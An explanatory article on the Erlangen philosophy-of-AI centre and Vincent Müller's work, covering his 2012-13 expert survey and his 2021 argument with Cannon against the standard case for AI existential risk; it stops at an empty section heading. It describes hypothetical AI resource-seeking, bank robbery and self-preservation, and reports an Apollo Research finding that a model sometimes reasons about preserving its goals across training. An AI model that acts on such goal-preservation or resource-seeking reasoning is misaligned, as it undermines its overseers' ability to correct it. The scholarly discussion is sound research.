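# The Centre for Philosophy and AI Research at Erlangen and Vincent C. Müller's Work on AI Risk

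## From a conference in Thessaloniki to a centre in Erlangen

The Centre for Philosophy and AI Research (PAIR) is at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU) in Bavaria, Germany. It has around a dozen researchers, and the philosopher Vincent C. Müller is its director. FAU set it up in 2022 with money from a professorship awarded to Müller by the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, a German research funder. PAIR divides its work between theory (what AI is and could become) and ethics (what it ought to be).

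Müller joined the debate about the dangers of AI before the centre was founded. In 2012 and 2013 he and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom surveyed experts on when machines would match humans at most jobs. In 2021 he and Michael Cannon, then his doctoral student, argued that the standard case for fearing such machines is unsound. He has also run a conference series on the philosophy of AI since 2011, and many of the people and publications connected with the centre come from that series.

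That debate uses four main terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human ability across most tasks. Müller (2016), in *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, uses Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Much of the worry about superintelligence is that alignment might fail in a system that nobody could then correct.

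### Thessaloniki, 2011

Müller taught at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, Greece, from 1998 to 2019, according to his *Terse CV*. In 2011 he also took up a fellowship at Oxford, where he worked until 2015 at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group on large-scale risks. In October 2011 he held a two-day conference in Thessaloniki called "Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence" (PT-AI). Its acknowledged sponsors included an Oxford programme on the impacts of future technology.

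The Thessaloniki meeting had 52 speakers. Müller (2011), in *Report for "The Reasoner"*, sorted them into two groups. The first holds that intelligence requires certain mental properties and asks whether an artificial system could have them. The second wants more intelligent behaviour and doesn't aim at mental properties. Most of the discussion came from the first group. Müller placed Bostrom, who spoke on the consequences of machine superintelligence, in the second.

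That placement matters for the later argument about risk. Someone can worry about what a machine will do without deciding whether it understands anything, but someone who thinks intelligence requires understanding may doubt that the dangerous machine is possible. Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of AI, opened the conference with a warning in line with the second view. He described a "first step fallacy", in which researchers succeed at a first step and conclude that the remaining steps will follow directly.

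Müller edited the invited papers as a 2012 issue of the journal *Minds and Machines*. It contained Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will", in which he stated the orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. The next paper in the issue was Dreyfus's history of first step fallacies. In his preface, *Introduction*, Müller (2012) tied both papers to the revived ambition of building a universal intelligence and called the idea of machines surpassing humans "now acceptable". The other contributors wrote mostly on older questions, such as which physical systems compute in a way that suffices for cognition. The remaining conference papers went into a 415-page Springer book.

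### The Oxford meeting on the risks of AGI

On 10 and 11 December 2012, fourteen months after the Thessaloniki conference, the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on the "Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence". Müller and Bostrom ran its academic side. It directly followed the annual meeting of the AGI community, researchers who want to return to AI's original aim of human-level general ability. One of the hosts' announcements, *AGI Impacts conference in Oxford in December*, reproduced the call for papers, which came with a prize from the Singularity Institute, a Californian group that soon renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

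Müller (2014) reports in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* that the AGI researchers themselves had suggested the link, and that most of their roughly 150 participants stayed for the talks about risk. The organisers received 39 papers and accepted 11. Nine of these and two keynotes became a 2014 special issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. Müller dropped "impacts" from the title because the papers were mostly about risks.

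Steve Omohundro, an American AI researcher, wrote the opening paper. He had already given a keynote on the subject, outlined in *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro 2012). His example is a program whose only goal is to win at chess. More computing power and more money would help it win, so a capable enough program has reason to acquire both, and nothing in its goal rules out breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. A competent program could do this without malice if its designer specified nothing beyond the goal of winning. Omohundro proposed building systems that engineers can prove safe by formal methods.

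Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed a scheme for breaking forecasts about AI into comparable parts. They applied it to five famous forecasts, those of Dreyfus, the philosopher John Searle, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Omohundro and the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name. The forecasts did badly, and the optimistic ones did worst. This unflattering assessment came right after Omohundro's own paper in the issue. Müller referred readers to it on how far to trust the expert estimates that he and Bostrom had just collected.

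Several contributors asked whether an AI could have ethics. Miles Brundage argued that there are serious limits to giving a machine ethics, and traced them to the nature of ethics itself. András Kornai was more hopeful. He argued that an artificial agent with enough rationality and autonomy would necessarily come to understand what is moral. Müller pointed out that this contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Anders Sandberg asked whether a computer emulation of a laboratory animal's brain could suffer.

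In his editorial, Müller thought even a small chance of catastrophe, say 3%, was enough to justify research, since anyone would get off a plane with a 3% chance of crashing. He used the comparison only to defend studying the problem, and did not call for anyone to stop building AI. But he doubted whether rigorous study was possible yet. Proposals to make a superintelligence friendly, or to confine it, assume that it would be an agent with goals, "rather like us", but it might have no goals. And if having goals requires the capacity for pleasure and pain, then people could wrong an AI that has goals. He feared that work on something so little known would end up resembling "theological speculation".

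Müller had also changed his mind about the term "singularity", which refers to the supposed point at which machines overtake human intelligence. He wrote that by 2014 the term was "pretty much discredited in academic circles" and was becoming the trademark of an ideology. None of the papers in the issue used it for the future of AI. They discussed superintelligence or an intelligence explosion instead, so the topic Müller had found acceptable in 2012 continued under other names.

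Readers downloaded papers from the issue about 20,000 times in its first year, and the publisher asked for a book, which appeared in 2016. Müller called it the first edited volume on the risks of AI. That is slightly overstated, since the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, which he cites, already had a chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky on friendly AI. The book added a chapter by Daniel Dewey on how to reduce the risk from a fast jump to superintelligence. It also added one by Mark Bishop, who argued that there is no good reason to fear such a jump, because machines will lack consciousness, understanding and insight, and that people should worry about military AI instead.

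Müller saw a divide opening between an "existential risks" side and a "normal ethics" side, and he would not join either. He complained that writers in Bostrom's tradition had dismissed consciousness and intentionality in a footnote. He also disagreed with Bishop, arguing that if superintelligence is even possible, someone should study the consequences.

### The series after 2012

The second PT-AI conference took place in Oxford in September 2013, with Daniel Dennett, Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the speakers. Müller and Bostrom published their expert survey in the resulting book, *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In the book's introduction, *New Developments in the Philosophy of AI*, Müller (2016) identified two changes in the field: AI was moving away from cognitive science, and its long-term risks "now appear to be a worthy concern".

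Müller moved to the University of Leeds in 2016 and held the third conference there the next year. By then risk was a regular topic. PT-AI's *General Information* listed "Risk to humanity & AI safety" among the ethical themes and superintelligence among the basic concepts. By the time of the fourth conference, in Gothenburg in September 2021, Müller was a professor at Eindhoven University of Technology. The Gothenburg call, also titled *General Information*, kept both entries and added bias, fairness, privacy and manipulation to the ethical themes, covering harms that existing systems can cause. Cannon, whose doctorate Müller supervised at Leeds and Eindhoven, was on the programme committee.

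The fifth conference, in December 2023, was the first in Erlangen and the first under the shorter name PhAI. The committee accepted 18% of 181 submissions, according to the Society for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence's *Philosophy of AI Conference (PhAI 2023)* page. The book from the 2023 conference came out in May 2026. At the sixth conference, in Amsterdam in October 2025, the philosopher Markus Kneer gave the opening keynote on "Value Forks and AI Alignment", according to PhAI's programme.

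The Amsterdam papers are going to the organisers' own journal, *Philosophy of AI*. Müller and his colleagues had founded it at the Erlangen meeting, along with the Society for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence, which now runs the conferences, although the editors date the journal to January 2024 in its *About the Journal*. Müller edits it with Guido Löhr of Amsterdam, formerly his postdoctoral researcher in Eindhoven. According to *About the Journal*, they started it because existing journals such as *Minds and Machines* also cover topics outside AI or outside philosophy. The journal is free for both authors and readers.

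### Money and people at Erlangen

The Humboldt Professorship brought €3.5 million, and FAU added about €1.5 million. The Humboldt Foundation, in *Vincent C. Müller*, described the task as building an international centre and helping to develop a guiding vision of "humane AI" for Germany. In late 2022 Müller told FAU's magazine, in *The philosophy of artificial intelligence*, that he would also use the money to finish a handbook of the philosophy of AI and a book on whether machines can think. In 2017 the Leeds organisers expected the handbook in 2019, but in 2026 PAIR still lists both books as under contract.

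Sources differ on when the Humboldt grant ends. Müller gives its term as 2022 to 2027, but PAIR's *Director of Research* (2023), a job advertisement from June 2023, gives an end date of about September 2028. PAIR told applicants that it intended to make the post permanent, but that this depended on later funding. PAIR's *Visiting Fellowships*, the call for guest researchers in 2027, says for each of its two rounds that "funding is not assured yet".

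Most of the newer grants are small or go largely to other institutions. The largest sum in PAIR's *Funded Projects*, about €32 million, is for the whole of "Transforming Human Rights", a research cluster that won its funding in May 2025 and in which Müller is one investigator. A Bavarian master's programme on AI in biomedicine brings PAIR about €250,000 up to 2032, and a Norwegian project on creativity in the cultural sector brings €22,000. Other grants fund work on pain, psychedelics and the engineering of sensory experience. No project on the list has superintelligence, existential risk or alignment in its title, so research on those subjects at Erlangen probably relies on the Humboldt money, which Müller can spend as he likes. He called that freedom "a rare luxury" in *What AI is, what it can be and what it should be*, an FAU interview from a few months into the professorship.

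PAIR began hiring in earnest in 2023, when it advertised for a director of research and four doctoral students. In spring 2025 it had 14 core members: the director, the director of research, seven research fellows, four doctoral students and one administrator. By February 2026 it had a dozen researchers plus support staff, according to its *PhD in Ethics of AI*, and was looking for two more doctoral students.

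PAIR's *Directorate* lists two members besides Müller. Sascha Benjamin Fink, director of research since 2024, came from a junior professorship in neurophilosophy at Magdeburg. His work on consciousness explains the grants on pain and psychedelics. Miriam Gorr, the assistant director, wrote her doctorate on how to determine the moral status of intelligent machines.

### Where AI risk sits among the centre's themes

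PAIR sums up its programme in three questions: what AI is, what it could be, and what it should be. PAIR's *Research Themes* lists ten headings under theory, including intelligence, computation, meaning, rational choice and consciousness. It lists ten more under ethics, including "superintelligence & existential risk", privacy, fairness, moral status and AI policy.

An earlier, longer version of the list, published in PAIR's *Research* in spring 2025, gave the subject more space, with separate entries for the alignment problem, "Superintelligence and X-Risk", and whether anyone can or should stop or slow progress in AI. In late 2025 the centre also named the topics it then thought most fruitful: agency, intention, perception, the limits of machine learning, AI in education and research, philosophical method, well-being and human rights. Existential risk is not among them, but agency and intention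 are, and Müller had objected in 2014 that the usual picture of a dangerous superintelligence assumes an agent with goals.

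## The 2012–13 survey of experts on machine intelligence

In 2012 some people expected superintelligent AI within a few decades and feared for humanity, while others ignored the idea or thought it science fiction. Müller and Bostrom (2016) explained in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that they ran their survey to find out what experts thought. They also wanted the answers for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

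Müller and Bostrom had a few earlier polls for comparison. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. At a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth College, 41% of 123 participants said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom polled 35 people at a conference, and the median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2050.

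Müller and Bostrom didn't expect accurate predictions. They noted that forecasters tend to put the arrival of human-level AI about 25 years away, whatever the year.

### The definition and the four groups

The survey's central term was "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom coined it because they thought existing terms such as "singularity", "artificial general intelligence" and even "artificial intelligence" would associate the questionnaire with particular camps. They also avoided "human-level intelligence", which is hard to define and which some experts resist. Because their definition covers only what a machine can do, respondents could give a date for HLMI without deciding whether such a machine would understand anything, the question that had divided the speakers in Thessaloniki.

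They sent the questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013:

- PT-AI: 88 participants in Müller's 2011 conference, mostly theorists and often sceptical of claims that progress would be easy.
- AGI: 111 participants in the two Oxford conferences of December 2012, most of whom did technical work.
- EETN: about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
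- TOP100: the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, who were older than the average academic and often American.

Müller and Bostrom received 170 replies to 549 invitations, a response rate of 31%. The rate ranged from 10% in the Greek association to 65% among the AGI participants. People in the first two groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised, so they knew who was asking, and they supplied 115 of the 170 replies. Probably slightly fewer than 170 people replied, because Müller and Bostrom counted anyone in two groups once in each.

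### Dates and outcomes

The first question was about which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, partly to make respondents think about what HLMI would require before they gave a date. Cognitive science came first, with 48%. Artificial neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems, came fourth with 40%. About 18% ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim".

Respondents then gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that science would continue without major disruption. The years below are medians for each group. The last two columns show the mean probability of a bad long-run outcome if HLMI exists.

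| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Both bad outcomes | Existential catastrophe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% | 18% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% | 24% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% | 18% |

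The overall median for an even chance was 2040, the same as the AGI group's. The medians for the other three groups were 2048 or 2050, which is presumably why the paper's abstract gives the range as "around 2040-2050". The mean was much later, 2081, because respondents could enter any year up to 5000 and a few gave very distant ones.

Respondents could also answer "never". Only 1.2% did so for a 10% chance and 4.1% for a 50% chance, but 16.5% did for a 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages. Treating them as very late dates would probably push the 90% median past 2075 and hardly move the other two medians. Oddly, about 30 people said no method would ever contribute to HLMI, but only seven answered "never" for a 50% chance. The rest of the 30 must have given a year anyway or skipped the question.

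AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, which takes its table from Bostrom's book, lists the most-cited authors' medians as 2022, 2040 and 2075. These match the figures for all respondents together, so someone probably copied the wrong row. The published paper gives the most-cited authors' median date for an even chance as 2050, not 2040.

The third question was how soon superintelligence would follow HLMI. The median respondent saw a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and a 75% chance within 30 years. The groups disagreed most about the 30-year period, for which the AGI participants' median was 90% and the most-cited authors' was 50%.

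Respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average they gave 24% to "extremely good", 28% to "on balance good", 17% to "more or less neutral", 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The abstract reports the 31% total for the two bad outcomes as "about one in three" but omits the 52% total for the two good ones.

### How much the mix of respondents matters

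AGI participants supplied 72 of the 170 replies and gave the two bad outcomes 36%, against 21% from the most-cited authors. The total therefore depends on how many people from each group happened to reply. The calculation below is not in the paper, but its figures are enough to do it. With every reply counting equally, the total is

(43 × 35 + 72 × 36 + 26 × 19 + 29 × 21) / 170 ≈ 31%.

If the four groups count equally instead, it is

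(35 + 36 + 19 + 21) / 4 ≈ 28%.

Existential catastrophe alone falls from 18% to 14%. If only the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors are counted, the two bad outcomes total about 20%. Nobody knows what share of the field each group represents, so none of these weightings is the correct one. But even the least worried group gave the two bad outcomes a combined probability of nearly one in five.

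Müller and Bostrom described the split as one between "theoretical" groups (PT-AI and AGI) and "technical" ones. But by their own account, the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. A likelier explanation is that many of these participants had come to Oxford to discuss general AI and its risks, and people are more likely to attend a conference on a subject they think matters.

### Refusals and complaints

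Someone who thinks HLMI is a confused idea has little reason to answer a survey about when it will arrive. Dreyfus refused to take part, writing "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and calling it a waste of time.

Müller and Bostrom checked whether such people were missing from the results by picking 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and urging them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI expected it later than the median but earlier than the mean. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, though they admitted that the sample was too small for confidence. The check can settle very little, because the other 25 still didn't answer and people who agree with Dreyfus are the least likely to give in to a second request.

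Some who did reply also objected, and their remarks are in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. Several disliked the phrase "most human professions". Rolf Pfeifer pointed out that professions keep changing, so the list will be different by the time anything like HLMI exists. An anonymous respondent noted that the threshold depends on how professions are counted, since "scientist" can be one profession or hundreds. The same person wondered whether a separate system for each profession would qualify, in which case HLMI might already exist. Bishop thought a machine might master several narrow fields without ever combining them, and he suspected that the sample was too optimistic. Müller and Bostrom accepted part of this criticism, writing that in hindsight they might have said what they meant by "most".

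Tom Ziemke's complaint affects the risk figures more directly. For the last two questions, respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist, even if they believed it won't, and he thought this would make their answers very hard to interpret. Richard Sutton added that the question about outcomes had no baseline. The significance of an 18% chance of catastrophe with HLMI depends on how much danger humanity would face without it. Stuart Russell drew the opposite lesson, writing that it was "time to grow up" and that the field needed to take itself seriously.

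Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to get well-founded predictions. They still concluded that the experts' answers should be "reason enough" to study the effects of superintelligence before it is too late. They also argued, more modestly, that they knew of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI would stop or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity. This second argument doesn't rely on the survey, so problems with the sample don't affect it. It is also much weaker than the case for existential risk that Müller later attacked.

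### How expert dates have moved

Müller and Bostrom hoped that someone would repeat their exact questionnaire. The main later surveys used stricter definitions, so their dates aren't directly comparable with 2040. In the series run by the research group AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means AI that can do every task unaided, and do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

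Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2058, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*, a report on a 2019 survey that found no significant change. People who took part in both surveys moved their date later, from 2062 to 2076. The median then fell by 13 years in a single year, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Yet researchers in 2023 gave machines an even chance of being able to fully automate every occupation only by 2116. Doing every task, as HLMI would, sounds almost the same as doing every occupation, so the 69-year gap suggests that these dates depend heavily on the wording of the question.

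The newest comparable survey, from spring 2026, is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It covers AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of predicting world events. Here AGI means a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition requires much better performance than Müller and Bostrom's "typical human" standard, but it leaves out physical work.

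The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it does not happen this century, the experts' overall chance of it happening by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%. Superforecasters gave a median year of 2047. Experts also disagree widely, which medians do not show. In a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of experts saw an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter saw only a 30% chance.

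### The 2012–13 dates and AI in 2026

By the end of 2022, no machine could do most human professions. This is consistent with the survey's estimate of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, which implied a 90% chance that it would not exist by then.

By December 2026 the best AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This still isn't HLMI on the ordinary reading of the definition, since most professions involve more than software, and many involve physical work. But 2040 is 14 years away, and experts have lately tended to underestimate AI progress. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the software tasks that any model could complete with 80% success by the end of the year would take a human. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR estimated 3.1 hours for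 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all underestimated AI progress. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to move the surveys' predicted dates earlier, though 18 months is a short test for forecasts that span decades.

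Some forecasters now give much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that sometime in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They changed their forecast after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Their milestone covers only one profession, so it could arrive well before HLMI.

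Estimates of the danger have changed less than estimates of when HLMI will arrive. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that respondents to the 2023 survey gave a mean probability of 16.2% that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. This is close to the 18% that Müller and Bostrom reported for existential catastrophe, although their question assumed that HLMI would exist. The median in 2023 was only 5%, so a minority with high estimates had raised the mean. Müller and Bostrom gave only means for this question, and their typical respondent may also have been far less worried than 18% suggests.

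O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). According to Tech Brew (2025), which covered an early version, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks. The researchers answered in summer 2024, before reasoning models arrived. More recently, Sandle reported a new survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

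## The 2021 argument that the case for existential risk is unsound

A survey can record how worried experts are, but not whether they have good reasons. Müller turned to the reasons in a 2021 article for the philosophy journal *Ratio*. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstructed what they took to be the standard argument for existential risk from AI and concluded that nobody had yet made it sound. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. Their reconstruction has three lines:

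- Singularity claim: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
- Orthogonality thesis: a system could have any goals, however intelligent it is.
- Conclusion: superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon introduce the singularity claim with a passage from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that far surpassed people at all such work could therefore design better machines, and so on. For the dates, they cite the survey that Müller ran with Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The argument depends on this thesis because a superintelligence that was certain to be ethical would presumably be no threat. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, so it turns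 everything, including people, into paperclips.

Müller and Cannon don't reject either premise. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In the singularity claim, a superintelligence has more of what humans have. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence, and they take it to include the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is only skill at finding means to a given goal, which they call instrumental intelligence. Its usual formal model is expected utility theory. The agent has a utility function U, which gives a number to every outcome o, and it chooses the action a with the highest value of

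EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, and the sum runs over all outcomes. A more intelligent agent estimates the probabilities better and finds better actions. But U is an input, and nothing in the calculation changes it.

Müller and Cannon then mark each use of "intelligence" with a "g" for general or an "i" for instrumental. The singularity claim is about AI with superhuman general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is about levels of instrumental intelligence, and the conclusion is about AI that is superintelligent in both senses. Both premises may be true when read this way, but the conclusion does not follow from them because they use "intelligence" in different senses.

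Müller and Cannon consider the objection that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. They accept that this is plausible, but answer that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part of a mind, while a system would need the whole mind to escape human control.

### Using one meaning throughout

Müller and Cannon consider the case in which intelligence is general in both premises. People can reflect on their goals, including on ethical grounds, and someone raised to value only paperclips could come to see that as a mistake. Müller and Cannon ask why an intellect far beyond ours couldn't do the same. They list four possible answers: it might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but never do so, reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They reject all four because humans sometimes reflect on their goals,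 revise them and act accordingly.

Intelligence could also be read as instrumental in both premises. Game-playing programs already have superhuman instrumental intelligence, and they are harmless. A chess program has no information about anything outside its board, not even what the pieces look like. Omohundro's dangerous chess program reasons about electricity, computing power and its own survival. Müller and Cannon say it has gone outside its "frame", the range of things it treats as relevant to its problem. They compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

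Stuart Russell has argued that a robot would protect itself without anyone programming it to, because it "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". This is an example of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the idea that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Müller and Cannon reply that a system able to work this out has already widened the frame of what it considers, and they see no reason why that frame should stop short of its own goals.

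Their example is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and massively improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. On the standard picture, they say, some thoughts are accessible to it and others are not:

- Accessible: it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent; it can't win if someone turns it off; dominating the world would improve its chances; so would killing all humans.
- Not accessible: winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery; it is responsible for its actions; world domination may involve suffering and violate rights; killing all humans has negative utility; keeping a promise is better than breaking it; stabbing the opponent hurts them and is best avoided; some things matter more than winning at Go; consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones; some goals are better than others; more overall utility is better than less.

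They call the line between the two lists arbitrary. They accept that notions of intelligence may form a continuum, and that some design might produce a system that reflects on its intermediate goals but not its final ones. They leave that possibility for other writers to explore, although most of the replies depend on it.

### Two possible rescues, and what they concede

Müller and Cannon consider two extra assumptions that might save the argument. One is relativism about goals. If no goal is better than any other, even the most intelligent system has nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals, and the orthogonality thesis holds for general intelligence too. But then, they say, human extinction is a "risk" only according to some people's ethics, and those who warn of it have neither stated nor defended this assumption. They add that there are some arguments that human extinction would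 be the best outcome ethically, though they don't endorse that view.

The other assumption is that a system could see what is right and have no motivation to do it. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. Kant held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it, and Hume denied this. Müller and Cannon think the assumption would need a lot of support, and that it would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. They also ask whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible, and whether it would be dangerous. These questions miss the worry, because a paperclip maximiser is motivated to make paperclips and lacks only moral motivation.

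Müller and Cannon conclude that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly, and that this might amount to a catastrophic risk, a category that includes disasters short of extinction. They add that they may be wrong or may have missed a better argument, and that the stakes justify more research.

### Being able to change a goal and having a reason to

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, commented on a draft of the paper and replied to the published version in September 2021. His reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström 2021), goes through Müller and Cannon's four possible answers. He agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals, since the definition of superintelligence requires it. He also agrees that it would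 act on any goal it adopted, since in AI research a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal, as this may depend on its design.

He disagrees with them about whether the system would revise its goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers switching to preserving ecosystems. Since it has not yet switched, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching will nearly always mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. In the notation above, the system uses its present U to evaluate the action "replace U".

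In Häggström's exception, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximiser changes its goal because doing so will produce more paperclips. It can therefore revise its goal, but ethics plays no part in the revision.

This reply shows that a system able to reflect on its goals would not necessarily revise them. It doesn't prove that every capable system will keep its goals, because it assumes that the system already has a stable final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than office supplies. Häggström answered that a system which switched goals for that reason had never really had the goal of maximising paperclips. He now admits that this answer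 is slightly circular.

Humans are Müller and Cannon's main evidence that intelligent beings revise their goals. Häggström thinks people change course because they don't know clearly what they want, whereas an AI with a precisely specified goal would know. Leonard Dung, then a research fellow at PAIR, disputes his own director's argument in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). He suggests that the human counterparts of an AI's final goal may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which he says people don't revise. This isn't quite convincing, since hunger strikers do put something else ahead of eating, even if the hunger remains. He argues more convincingly that humans and AI systems are very different, and that an AI's goals may come from a process its reasoning doesn't affect.

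Cannon also posted the paper online and asked for criticism, and both he and Müller joined the discussion. One objection was that human history doesn't support the hopeful reading, since highly intelligent people have pursued very different goals for decades, some of them monstrous. Stepping back from a task also doesn't lead everyone to the same conclusion. In the paper, an adult playing chess with a child sees that the point is enjoyment and lets the child win. Another adult could step back just as far, decide that the child must learn that life is hard, and play to crush the child. Reflection might also come too late, if a system first considers ethics long after it has taken over the world. Cannon and Müller answered that they assumed only that the results of reflection would not be random, which still allows those results to be bad, and admitted that they had no theory of how goals relate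 to one another.

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape later models. In their examples, it seems to be protecting goals it thinks its developers want, and they warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way. They were not writing about orthogonality, but their finding shows that a present-day system can reason about its future goals and use that reasoning to preserve them, much as one would expect from Häggström's argument. It doesn't show that GLM-5.3 has a stable final goal, or that it has ever examined one and decided to keep it. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of the model's attempts to earn reward in training.

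### Leaving the chessboard

Müller and Cannon also claimed that a purely instrumental system couldn't leave its narrow task without becoming able to question its goal. But a system can have a wide view of the world without questioning its final goal. They quote the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments", so instrumental intelligence in this sense is already broad. A chess program considers only chess moves because its designers gave it a model of nothing else. If they gave it a model of the whole world, it could consider many more ways to win, but its goal would be the same.

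Häggström similarly argues that a superintelligence would constantly reflect on its instrumental goals, which it pursues only as steps towards something else, because the purpose of instrumental intelligence is to choose good steps. A robot reflects in this way when it works out that it can't fetch coffee if it's dead. He concludes that the standard argument needs only instrumental intelligence in both premises, and he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

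Critics in the online discussion cited AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns about its surroundings and maximises a fixed reward. In theory, it would plan better than people in a huge range of environments and never change its goal. The reply was that AIXI can't reason about goals, as the paper had noted. That is a fair answer to anyone who offers AIXI as a *reflective* agent with a fixed goal. But it implies that a system could be highly capable well beyond a single board game without reflecting on its goal, which Müller and Cannon had doubted. No computer could run the full AIXI, so the example shows only that the idea of such a system is coherent.

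### Knowing what is right without caring

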